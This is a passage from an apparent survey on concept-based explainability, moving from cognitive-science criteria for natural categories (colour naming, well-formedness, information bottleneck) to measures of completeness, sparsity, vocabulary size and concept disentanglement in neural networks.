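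### A score for a whole set of categories

Douven and Gärdenfors give no formula that combines the five criteria. The nearest thing to one is a measure of "well-formedness" that they take from Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007). A set of categories is well-formed if items in the same category are as similar as possible and items in different categories are as dissimilar as possible. With similarity running from 0 to 1, the score is

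S = sum of sim(x, y) over all pairs in the same category

D = sum of 1 − sim(x, y) over all pairs in different categories

W = S + D

Take four items at positions 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line, and let their similarity be exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Items one step apart have a similarity of about 0.37, and items three or more steps apart have a similarity close to 0. Counting each pair once gives these scores:

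| Grouping | S | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1, and 4 with 5 | 0.74 | 4.00 | 4.74 |
| 0 with 4, and 1 with 5 | 0.00 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 0 alone, and 1 with 4 and 5 | 0.37 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| Each item alone | 0.00 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Putting neighbours together scores best of the three ways of making two groups, as expected. Both groups in the third row are convex, since each is an unbroken stretch of the line, but this grouping scores even lower than the interleaved one above it. So well-formedness rules out many groupings that convexity allows.

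In the last row, neighbours have a similarity of 0.37, so a pair of them adds 0.37 to the score if they are together and 0.63 if they are apart. The score is therefore highest when every item is in its own group, which is a weakness of this measure. To get useful categories from this example, someone has to fix the number of groups first.

Many clustering algorithms have the same goal, including k-means, which ACE uses to group pieces of images. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* equates the score with correlation clustering, a known problem in computer science. The same reasoning helps explain why people usually call a dog a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "dachshund". Animals differ too much from one another, and dachshunds are too similar to other dogs.

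### The evidence from colour words

The main evidence comes from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 Munsell colour chips. 320 of the chips cover 40 hues at 8 levels of brightness, each at the highest saturation available, and the other 10 range from black to white.

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal placed the chips in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. Their program split the chips at random into three, four, five or six categories, then kept moving single chips to whichever category raised W the most. It repeated this from 20 random starts. The best partitions closely resembled the colour vocabularies of many languages, even though the program used no data about words.

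The team also tested real vocabularies by moving all of a language's colour boundaries along the hue scale by the same amount. If the original boundaries suit the shape of colour space, this shift should lower the score, and for most languages it did. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, looked at the 15 surveyed languages with six colour terms and found that 13 scored highest with their boundaries unshifted.

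Those languages had a smaller advantage over random partitions, scoring higher on average than about 654 of 1,000. Jraissati and Douven generated each partition by choosing six random points and assigning each chip to the nearest point. The comparison is demanding because such partitions are already made of Voronoi cells, but well-formedness still doesn't distinguish real vocabularies very sharply.

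The prediction fails for eleven categories, the number of basic colour terms in English and French. The best partition that Jraissati and Douven found has no category for red, and divides the shades that French speakers call "rouge" between orange and dark purple. It also has cyan and teal categories, for which French has no basic terms. Ten shifted versions of the French vocabulary scored higher than the real one, as did 841 of 1,000 random partitions. The fit worsened mainly between nine and ten categories. Jraissati and Douven suggest that cultural influences, such as contact between communities, matter more in larger vocabularies. In the vowel study, too, one principle worked well for small systems but less well for large ones.

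### Learning and communication

Douven and Gärdenfors describe an experiment in which Xu, Dowman and Griffiths tested whether learning itself shapes colour categories. Participants saw examples of how some colour chips had been named, then classified other chips. Their answers became the examples for the next group, and this continued for 13 "generations". The categories quickly came to resemble those of real languages. Douven and Gärdenfors take this as strong evidence that such systems are learnable, though the participants already knew colour words, which may have influenced their answers. In a similar experiment on spatial relations, which ran for ten generations, the categories became more informative over time.

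Communication could have the same effect. Jäger and van Rooij analysed a game in which a sender sees a point in a space and picks one of a few words, and a receiver guesses the point from the word. Both score higher the closer the guess is to the point. They proved that the game has a stable solution in which both players divide the space into the same Voronoi cells, which are convex, so shared convex categories can arise without anyone aiming for them.

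Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, turn the conflict between parsimony and informativeness into a single equation. In their model, a speaker has a shade in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to work out the shade. An efficient vocabulary minimises

complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is how much information the word carries about the speaker's intended meaning. Accuracy measures how well the listener can recover that meaning, and β sets how much accuracy counts. When β is 1 or less, a single word for everything is optimal. As β grows, categories split until every chip has its own word.

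Complexity measured in bits depends on how people use the words as well as how many there are. If a language has four colour words with sharp boundaries and speakers use them equally often, its complexity is 2 bits. If speakers instead use one word 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, its complexity is only about 0.24 bits. The measure also accounts for blurred boundaries, where speakers disagree about which word to use for a colour chip.

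Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on the 110 survey languages and American English. All of them came close to the theoretical limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a similar model that measured complexity by the number of colour terms. The model's artificial vocabularies were also more like the real ones, with a dissimilarity score of 0.18 compared with 0.47. But the researchers chose β separately for each language to give the best fit, so the results show that languages are efficient for their level of complexity, not which level is best.

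They also had to estimate how often speakers need to talk about each colour, which they did from naming data. To check that this hadn't built the answer into the model, they left out a fifth of the languages at a time and tested the model on those.

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach from colour to artifacts and animals. It finds that a sequence of efficient vocabularies reproduces parts of a known hierarchy in how languages name animals.

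*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) argues that the two processes described above, learning and communication, together account for efficient colour vocabularies.

### Objections and revisions

Most of the detailed evidence still concerns colour, as Douven and Gärdenfors acknowledge. They say they know of no other field with such rich data on categories. Jraissati and Douven (2018), in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*, point out that little was known about how people categorise even duller colours, because the survey chips are nearly all highly saturated.

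Another objection is that several systems might be equally good. If colour space were perfectly round, one could rotate all the boundaries together and get different concepts with the same score. Douven and Gärdenfors reply that real colour space has bumps and hollows, so a rotation usually changes the score. They can't guarantee this for other spaces, and they accept that some may have more than one optimal system. Near-ties may also explain why cultures have different concepts, because a community with a good enough system has little reason to look for a better one. If the same holds for explanations, there may be no single correct list of concepts for a model.

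A more serious gap is that the results don't explain the number of categories, such as why a language has six colour terms and not five. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal set this number by hand, and standard methods for choosing it automatically fail on the colour data. The results therefore fit well with informativeness but provide little support for parsimony.

Scholz and Vosgerau object to the word "natural". They argue that the criteria identify concepts that are economical for the mind, a property they call cognitive sparseness, but reveal little about how the world is divided. The criteria can exclude contrived concepts such as "grue", but not fictional ones such as "orc" and "wizard", which are probably as easy to learn and distinguish as many real kinds. They add that the account works best for concepts close to perception, while scientific concepts are often abstract and hard to learn.

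Ease of use is a legitimate goal in itself when explaining a model, so the first half of this criticism is a weak objection. The second half is more serious, because a list of concepts could meet all five criteria and have nothing to do with what the model computes, just as "orc" is an easy concept that refers to nothing.

Douven has since tried to extend the account to scientific concepts. According to Scholz and Vosgerau, he borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the laws of nature are the axioms of the system that best describes the facts. They doubt this is enough, because cognitive criteria can't ensure that the concepts refer to the right properties.

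Concepts that span several domains should also be coherent, meaning that their properties in different domains go together. "Dog" covers shape, sound and behaviour, and is useful because an animal shaped like a dog will probably also bark. One way to measure this coherence is by how much of the variation among a concept's members lies along a single direction. "Bird" should score higher than "chair" on this measure, because chairs share a function but vary widely in their physical properties.

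*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes that a division of experience into concepts is natural if describing the parts separately takes few more bits than describing the whole. This criterion needs no similarity space. Description length here means the length of the shortest program that can produce the data, which no algorithm can compute in general, so any application would need approximations.

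### Comparison with criteria from explainable AI

Researchers who extract concepts from models have also listed requirements for concepts, largely for other purposes. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE around three requirements. An example of a concept should make sense on its own, and different people should give it similar meanings (meaningfulness). Examples of a concept should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts (coherency). The concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly (importance).

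Coherency is almost the same as well-formedness, and people's success at picking out the odd image suggests that ACE achieves it. Importance has no equivalent among the five design criteria. To test it, the researchers removed each class's five most important concepts from images, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted pieces of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network correctly classified more than 80% of these images. A model can therefore identify a class from its concepts even when their arrangement would make no sense to a person.

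*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich et al., 2025) gives a second list of requirements, for a model that learns its own concepts without concept labels. The concepts should capture the key features of the input (representativity), support accurate predictions (completeness), and correspond to ideas that people understand (alignment). Each requirement has its own term in the training objective. The representativity term rewards the model for reconstructing the image from the concepts, and the completeness term rewards it for predicting the right label.

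The term for alignment is less convincing. It treats concepts as yes-or-no variables and keeps each one active at about a preset rate, such as 20% of images. This may encourage tidy concepts, but it doesn't depend on what people understand. The researchers therefore checked alignment separately, by comparing the concepts with existing annotations and by running a study in which 72 participants chose the image that best represented a concept, picked out one that didn't belong, and named sets of images.

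The three lists overlap only in part:

| Requirement | Design criteria for human concepts | ACE | Model that learns its own concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough concepts to remember | Parsimony | – | – |
| Good coverage of the inputs | Informativeness | – | Representativity |
| Similar members, distinct categories | Representation, contrast | Coherency | – |
| A meaning that people recognise | – | Meaningfulness | Alignment |
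| Easy to learn from examples | Learnability | – | – |
| Useful for the prediction | – | Importance | Completeness |

Readers can confuse "representation", which is how well a prototype stands for its own category, with "representativity", which is how much of the input all the concepts capture together. Importance and completeness also differ, because a concept can be necessary for a prediction even when the whole set of concepts isn't sufficient for it.

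Neither list from explainable AI includes parsimony or learnability, though De Santis, Bich and colleagues aim for few concepts to avoid overloading users. Douven and Gärdenfors weren't trying to explain a model, so none of their design criteria concern one. A good explanation has to meet both kinds of requirement.

### Applying the criteria to explanations

The studies of colour, vowels and spatial relations tested categories that people use to perceive and communicate, but none of them gave people an explanation of an AI model. We can therefore only infer, though reasonably, that a list of concepts with the same properties would be easier to use in an explanation. The support also varies by criterion. The transmission experiment tested learning directly, and the vowel study tested contrast. For colour, Douven and Gärdenfors judged representation and contrast mostly by looking at the shapes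 of the categories.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies the colour account to neural networks by analogy. A network's layer has limited capacity, as a vocabulary does, and clusters of activations correspond to colour categories. When a language gains a colour term, the boundaries of the other terms shift, and Räz suggests that a network's concepts may depend on one another in the same way. But researchers dispute whether networks compress information like this. Räz also notes that a network's concepts, unlike colour categories, may overlap or form a hierarchy.

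The first difference affects how one can use the criteria. In the colour studies, each chip belongs to one category, but a bird can have both a red crown and a striped chest. W isn't defined for a list of such concepts, because two birds can share one concept and differ on another.

The sensible remedy is to apply the criteria within a domain, such as crown colour or chest pattern. "Red", "yellow" and "black" are alternatives for the colour of a patch of feathers, and "striped", "spotted" and "plain" are alternatives for its pattern. We can then check whether the colours cover the crowns that occur, and whether a typical striped chest is easy to tell from a typical spotted one. "Red" and "striped" aren't alternatives, so there is no need to contrast them.

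This also shows a problem with yes-or-no concepts. The finch classifier divides crown colour into "red" and "not red". A bright red crown represents "red" well, but no single prototype could represent black, yellow and blue crowns together, so the answer "no" is much less informative than "yes".

Parsimony is different, because a reader has to deal with all the domains at once. Five crown colours, four chest patterns and three beak shapes are each small sets, but the whole explanation uses twelve concepts.

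## How many concepts should an explanation use?

The twelve bird concepts make up the whole vocabulary, but a reader looking at one photograph may need only three of them: the colour of the bird's crown, the pattern on its chest and the shape of its beak. So the size of the vocabulary and the number of concepts in a single explanation are separate choices.

Parsimony conflicts with completeness. A longer list of concepts usually accounts for more of what the model does, but it gives the reader more to check. Neither quality means much alone, since a list of one concept is as parsimonious as possible, and a list of every activation in the network is complete.

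### Vocabulary size and explanation length

*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) distinguishes parsimony, which concerns the total number of concepts, from sparsity, which is the share of concepts whose strength is close to zero in the explanation of one image. If nine of the twelve bird concepts are near zero for a photograph, the sparsity is 9 / 12 = 0.75, and the reader has three concepts to consider.

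Their measurements show why it helps to report both. They compared ways of explaining vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a grid of patches. On the CUB birds, CRAFT and their own method, PACE, both had a vocabulary of 100 concepts, but the sparsity was 0.25 for CRAFT and 0.63 for PACE. An average explanation therefore had about 75 active concepts with CRAFT and 37 with PACE. (The 100 was a setting and not a finding, because PACE can't work out how many concepts a dataset needs.)

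Sparsity is a proportion, so a very large vocabulary can score well and still overwhelm people. The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, so even a sparsity of 0.99 would leave 45 active.

Showing readers only the top few concepts from a large model can leave out much of what decides its predictions. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) took several bottleneck models trained on CUB, deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, and counted how many predictions changed. For the label-free model, 49% changed. For LaBo and LM4CV, two other models with concepts written by a language model, 81% and 98% changed. Only 0.12% changed for the researchers' own model, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class.

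### How many concepts people can handle

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and includes parsimony among seven desirable qualities. The measures it covers need no human participants, so they can count concepts but can't show how many are too many for a reader.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people how many concepts an explanation should use. One of their examples explains why a scene classifier labelled a photograph "bedroom" with a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from "bed" (+4.2) down to "flower" (−0.1). Existing methods use larger vocabularies, such as the 1,197 concepts that Network Dissection takes from Broden.

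The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifty saw explanations with 32 concepts, 25 saw explanations with 16, and 25 saw explanations with 8. The other 25 saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class. Participants in the concept groups looked at a photograph and marked each concept on the list as present or absent. As they did this, the screen showed changing scores for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

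| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Accuracy at predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% (± 27.7) | 64.8% (± 23.9) |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% (± 28.5) | 63.2% (± 26.9) |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% (± 24.9) | 63.6% (± 22.2) |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% (± 30.2) |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. If they describe differences between participants, the 15-point fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is about 2.3 times its standard error (6.6 points), so it's probably real. The 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example images is smaller than its standard error (7.7 points), so it could easily be due to chance.

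The accuracy column also mixes two kinds of result. For the example images, it reports the accuracy of people's own guesses. For the concept explanations, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated a score for each scene from the concepts a participant had marked, and counted the highest-scoring scene as the prediction. They used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give the model's answer, so every error in the concept rows comes from misjudged concepts. Random guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time.

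In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Bar charts showed what percentage of the model's predictions each explanation explained correctly, so people were weighing parsimony against something close to completeness. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay under 32 concepts. This is sensible advice, but it rests mostly on participants' preferences. The performance data don't show a limit at 32. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, accuracy hardly changed, and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. The longer lists also contained different concepts, which may have been harder to spot at any length. The recognition score counts only the concepts that people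 missed, not those they marked by mistake.

Participants also had to judge every concept themselves, whereas a reader of a bottleneck model sees the model's values and can check only the doubtful ones. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers point out that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list if it were more correct. Testing whether explanations help people make their own decisions requires other experiments.

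### How much of the model the concepts recover

The usual measure of completeness comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It compares how often one can predict the right label from the concepts alone with how often the full model gets it right, after subtracting what random guessing would achieve:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model accuracy − chance)

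Suppose a model with ten classes is right 90% of the time, and the concepts alone give the right label 75% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the score is (0.75 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.65 / 0.80 ≈ 0.81. The concepts account for about four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

To measure the accuracy from concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the concept values back into activations, then pass those activations through the rest of the original model. Keeping the original later layers ties the score more closely to that model than training a new classifier directly on the concepts would, because a new classifier might use the concepts differently to predict the labels.

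The number of concepts needed for a high score depends heavily on the task. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a score of 0.97. The network was right about 90% of the time and chance is 50%, so this score means the four concepts alone gave the right answer for roughly 89% of reviews. One negative concept included words like "worst" and "awful", another included words like "not" and "doesn't", and the other two concepts were mostly positive. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the same method started with 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates.

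Shortening a list of concepts requires deciding which ones to drop. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each concept's share is the average amount it adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the concepts. If concept A scores 0.5 alone, B scores 0.4 alone, and together they score 0.8, then A adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Its share is 0.45, and B's is 0.35.

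These shares are a poor guide to pruning when concepts overlap. If two copies of "red crown" each score 0.5 alone and still score 0.5 together, each gets a share of 0.25, so both could rank below a less useful concept with a share of 0.3. Someone who deletes everything under 0.3 would then lose both copies. It's safer to delete one concept at a time and recalculate the shares after each deletion.

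A concept can also affect the output more than another concept does and still contribute less to completeness. When the researchers added phrases from the "worst" and "awful" concept to the end of reviews, the average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 (higher means more positive). Phrases from the "not" and "doesn't" concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the "not" and "doesn't" concept had the larger share of completeness, 0.306 against 0.280. The researchers suspect that it helps with mildly negative reviews, which the harsher concept misses.

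One weakness of the completeness score is that it uses the true labels. A model and its concepts could both be right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different images. The score would be 1, even though the concepts wouldn't explain any of the model's mistakes.

Kůr and colleagues avoid this by comparing outputs with outputs. Their completeness error is the smallest typical difference between the model's outputs and any outputs that one could calculate from the concepts, so lower is better. Finding the best possible calculation is hard, but they prove that two easier measurements limit how large the error can be:

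completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how far the activations rebuilt from the concepts are from the originals. The fidelity error measures how much the model's output changes when it continues from the rebuilt activations. L is the most that the later layers can magnify a change in the activations, so with a reconstruction error of 0.2 and an L of 3, the fidelity error can't exceed 0.6.

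This result is useful because methods such as matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders already minimise reconstruction error, usually without checking completeness. But concepts can reconstruct the activations badly and still be complete, if the later layers don't use the information they lose. And when L is large, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

The framework also covers explanations that give each concept a contribution to the output. If the output is computed from the concepts as a weighted sum plus a constant, the contributions add up exactly to the model's output for the rebuilt activations. Someone who sees only the five largest contributions can then subtract them from the total to find how much the short list leaves out.

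None of these measures gives a reason to stop adding concepts. If every neuron counts as a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and the completeness error is zero, even though this explains nothing about the model.

### Why random words can score well

Tapli and colleagues built accurate models from random strings and Roman law, which shows that accuracy alone is a weak test of a vocabulary. Meaningless concepts pass that test more easily when there are many of them. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random phrases classified the CUB birds as well as the GPT-3 attributes did. With 64, their accuracy dropped sharply. When the attributes were selected well, 16 did about as well as the 312 that people had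 defined for the dataset.

Suppose a network represents each image with two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two arbitrary "concepts" have the values a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. Half the sum of these values is a₁, and half their difference is a₂. A classifier given only the concept values can therefore recover both activations, whatever the concepts are called.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. They consider a network with d activations and k concepts, each of which is a weighted sum of the activations with random weights. A linear classifier on these concepts tries to imitate a linear classifier on the activations themselves. Its expected squared error is at most

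λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

Here λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights of the classifier being imitated. With 512 activations, the middle factor is 0.875 for 64 concepts, 0.5 for 256 and zero for 512. So a random vocabulary loses nothing once it has as many concepts as the network has activations.

The theorem applies only to linear models. With the non-linear step that Tapli and colleagues recommend, replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the 100-class version of ImageNet.

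Tapli and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no training. For each image, they take the 100 best-matching concepts and use entropy to measure how evenly the match is spread across them. If all 100 matched equally well, the entropy would be about 4.61. Relevant concepts should score lower because a few should stand out. On the same version of ImageNet, relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the real bird attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, so the check is less informative for classes that look alike.

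### Comparing models at the same number of concepts

The theorem suggests that comparisons between vocabularies are fairer when each model can use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class. If three classes use four, five and six concepts, the NEC is 5. The researchers recommend comparing accuracy at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily inspect five concepts.

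To get there, they train the final classifier with a strong penalty on its weights, and relax the penalty until the average class uses about five concepts. They then delete the smallest weights to reach the exact number. Their own model also uses an object detector to find each concept in the training images, and drops any concept the detector never finds. These are the accuracies on CUB at an NEC of 5, with two different backbones:

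| Concepts | CLIP backbone | ResNet-18 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free model | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With the CLIP backbone, the restriction works as intended, and VLG-CBM is 35 points ahead of random concepts. With ResNet-18, VLG-CBM reaches 75.8%, only 7 points ahead of random concepts, which reach 68.9% and beat the label-free model by 15 points. Random concepts probably do so well here because ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so even a few random mixtures of its activations carry a lot of information about the species. Accuracy at an NEC of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without the random result for the same backbone.

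The NEC doesn't limit the size of the vocabulary either. With 200 species and five concepts each, a model could use up to 1,000 different concepts. Anyone auditing the whole model would have to read all of them, though this might not matter to someone checking a single prediction.

### Letting the task set the number

In most of these methods, a researcher picks the number of concepts in advance. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds concepts one at a time until adding more no longer helps. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, which has thousands of unnamed features, and an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", trained on the same backbone.

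In each round, the method finds the images for which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst. It then looks for regions of those images that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck, and shortlists the features that are active there. Each shortlisted feature gets a score for how well it matches the remaining errors:

score = (sum of activation × remaining error) / (length of the activation vector)

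Suppose the errors on three images are 2, 0 and 2. A feature with activations 1, 0 and 1 scores 4 / √2 ≈ 2.8, while one with activations 1, 1 and 1 scores 4 / √3 ≈ 2.3. The method adds the first feature because it is active only on the images with errors. The method stops when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher, several rounds bring no improvement, no useful candidates remain, or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

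The team tried this on six sets of images. The last column gives the difference from the teacher's accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easily distinguished classes) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (dog breeds) | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 (types of machine) | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
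| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The number of classes is a poor guide to the number of concepts needed. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion took 447 concepts, while classifying 102 kinds of flower took 166. Stammer and colleagues attribute the high number for lesions to a difficult, unbalanced task and an unreliable teacher. The number also depends on how the features are chosen. When the team chose features at random, the average vocabulary grew from 145 to 231 concepts, and the average shortfall in accuracy grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

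The reduction was larger for text. On a set of news articles, about 94 concepts gave the same accuracy (90.4%) as a classifier that used 31,477 features. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for 25,893 features.

All six image vocabularies have at least 32 concepts, but a single explanation can use far fewer. The team trains the final classifier to work with any number of concepts, taken in the order in which the method found them, so for each image it can stop as soon as it is confident enough. The classifier needed two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and three on one of a boxer dog, but it needed 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear. This seems better than setting one limit for everything, because the vocabulary can be chosen to suit the difficulty of the task while each explanation shows only as much of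 it as the reader has patience for.

The counts also depend on whether the concepts take continuous or yes-or-no values. Imagenette needed 34 concepts with continuous values but 90 with yes-or-no values, and the flowers needed 166 and 335. Continuous values can make up for missing concepts, so a short list of concepts with such values may hold more information than you could tell from their names.

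A person has a realistic chance of checking a short list of concepts. On Imagenette, an automated naming tool labeled one feature a "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. A person can find that mistake in a list of 34 concepts, but would be unlikely to find it among the 8,192 features of the original autoencoder. A small vocabulary doesn't correct the model it came from, however. AnyBottle selects whatever brings the bottleneck closer to the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading background, the bottleneck probably will too. It also can't select a concept that the autoencoder never learned.

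## How clearly must the concepts differ from one another?

A reader can check a list of 34 concepts but may still confuse those that lack contrast, meaning that they look too much alike. "Striped chest" contrasts well with "spotted chest" but not with "streaked chest".

A contrastive explanation answers a question about one prediction, of the form "why A and not B?", such as why a model labelled a bird "finch" and not "wren". The answer is whatever made the difference, perhaps the red crown. Contrast, by comparison, is a property of the whole vocabulary. The two are connected, since "its chest is streaked, not striped" won't help anyone who can't tell streaks from stripes.

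### Three kinds of overlap

The simplest kind of overlap is duplication. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) lists the fifteen concepts that a standard bottleneck model ranked highest in one bird example. All fifteen describe red or rufous (reddish brown) coloring on some part of the body, such as the throat, breast or crown. A reader learns little more from them than that the bird is reddish.

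Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that copies of a concept don't harm understanding as long as people can trace each one back to the same property. For example, a model might store a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. That seems right if the aim is only to name the concepts. But copies still cause trouble when someone uses them, as in the finch classifier with two concepts for the red crown, where correcting one left the label wrong.

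The second kind is polysemanticity, where one concept mixes several meanings. Marconato and colleagues describe naming concepts as a game in which a person turns "knobs" that each change one property of the input, and watches which of the model's concepts respond. If one concept responds to both colour and shape, the person can't tell which name to give it. Some mixtures are harmless. A model could record an object's position as an angle and a distance instead of two coordinates, and people would still recognise it as position, but nobody could make sense of a mixture of "nose shape" and "sky colour".

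The third kind is one meaning spread over several concepts. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) test for this with the niche impurity score. For each concept, they set aside the model's concept values that correlate most with it and train a small network to predict the concept from the rest. They repeat this with different cut-offs for "most" and average the results. A score of 0.5 means the remaining values predict the concept no better than guessing. A score near 1 means they also contain the concept, although none of them is labelled as that concept.

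### Concepts that go together in the world

Some concepts overlap because they occur together in the world, not because of the model. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) point out in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. Beards and neckties appear together in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because both appear mostly on men.

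*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a concept activation vector entangled if it also separates examples of another concept from non-examples. The TCAV score for the first concept then includes the effect of the second, and you can't tell this from the score.

Suppose a classifier relies on beards and ignores neckties. In a layer with two activations, let its gradient be (1, 0), the vector for "beard" (1, 0) and the vector for "necktie" (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity to "necktie" is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the sensitivity is positive for every image, the TCAV score for neckties is 1, the highest possible. *ICON decomposition* (2026) identifies this overlap between concept vectors as the reason methods like TCAV can flag a concept the model never used.

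#### The case for separating them

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, push the vectors apart by training them together to minimise

loss = (error of the individual vectors) + α × (overlap between the vectors)

The overlap is zero when all the vectors are at right angles. In the example above, the "necktie" vector would become (0, 1), and the sensitivity to neckties would correctly fall to 0.

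On CelebA's 40 concepts, the vectors became almost perpendicular to one another and still detected the concepts nearly as well as before. Detection improved slightly with a small α but dropped sharply with a large one, because the vectors then pointed in separate directions that no longer matched the concepts. Among the concepts, detection improved most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young".

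The separated vectors were better for editing images. The ordinary "necktie" vector added a moustache and glasses to a portrait along with the tie, while the separated vector added only the tie.

They also planted a shortcut by stamping a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared in 50% of the stamped photographs and 10% of the unstamped ones. Suppressing the date stamp with its ordinary vector made the network much less accurate on clean photographs, because this also suppressed related concepts. With the separated vector, the network did well on photographs with and without the stamp.

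#### The case for keeping them together

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object to treating decorrelation as a standard of quality. The true concept labels in CUB are highly correlated, so a model whose concepts were all independent would misdescribe birds. Their oracle impurity score instead compares the model's concepts with the labels. It measures how well each of the model's k concepts predicts every label, and how well the true labels predict one another:

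impurity = (2 / k) × √(sum of squared differences between the two)

Prediction scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Suppose there are two concepts, "grey wings" and "grey tail", and the true label of each predicts the other at 0.8. If the model's concepts also predict each other's labels at 0.8, and their own perfectly, the impurity is 0. If they predict each other's labels at 0.95, each contains extra information about the other, and the impurity is about 0.21. If someone decorrelates them completely, the cross-prediction falls to 0.5 and the impurity rises to 0.42, so by this measure complete decorrelation is worse than the extra information.

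A model's concept predictions can depend on irrelevant parts of the image even when its impurity score is low. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports scores of only 0.05 to 0.10 for models that differed widely in this dependence. The score compares predictions with labels, so it can't detect which parts of the image a model used.

Raman and colleagues also test whether models capture known relationships between concepts. In one experiment, each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 always had its own colour, so they expected the representation of "2", for example, to be closest to that of its colour. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept with a vector, failed this test for 13% of the concepts on average, while ordinary concept activation vectors passed every time. On CUB, however, the relationships found by either method changed considerably when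 the researchers repeated the training.

Raman and colleagues count it as a failure when a digit and its colour have dissimilar vectors, whereas Erogullari and colleagues aim for dissimilar vectors. The case for separating the vectors is stronger in this experiment, because "two" and "red" mean different things even if every 2 in the dataset is red, and a reader would want to know which of them the model uses.

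#### Which relationships to keep

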